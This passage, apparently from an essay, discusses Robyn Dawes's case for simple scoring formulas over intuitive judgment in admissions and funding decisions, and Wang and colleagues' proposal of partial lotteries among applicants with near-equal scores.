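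Dawes can accept much of their argument because his formulas were simple enough to work out by hand. He thinks fairness matters more to a person's dignity than a face-to-face meeting does. He remarks that some of the worst doctors talk at length with their patients, read no medical journals "and grieve at the funerals". In 1970 he proposed that a committee at the University of Oregon use a points system, based on merit and need, to divide fellowship cuts between departments. The committee told him that "you can't systemize human judgment", but it adopted such a system six months later because it had realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

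Dawes also thinks that a formula makes it clearer how little anyone can predict. His admissions formula correlated 0.4 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee, but a dean dismissed it because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula explained 16% of the variation and the committee 4%, and that the dean was wrong to assume that someone could predict the rest.

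Because of the same uncertainty, Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, in which a university draws at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. They do not recommend this for decisions such as bail. If scores and later success follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4, choosing the higher score picks the better of two random applicants about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a lottery. Drawing from a wide pool would give up much of that advantage, but a lottery among applicants with nearly equal scores would lose almost none of it.
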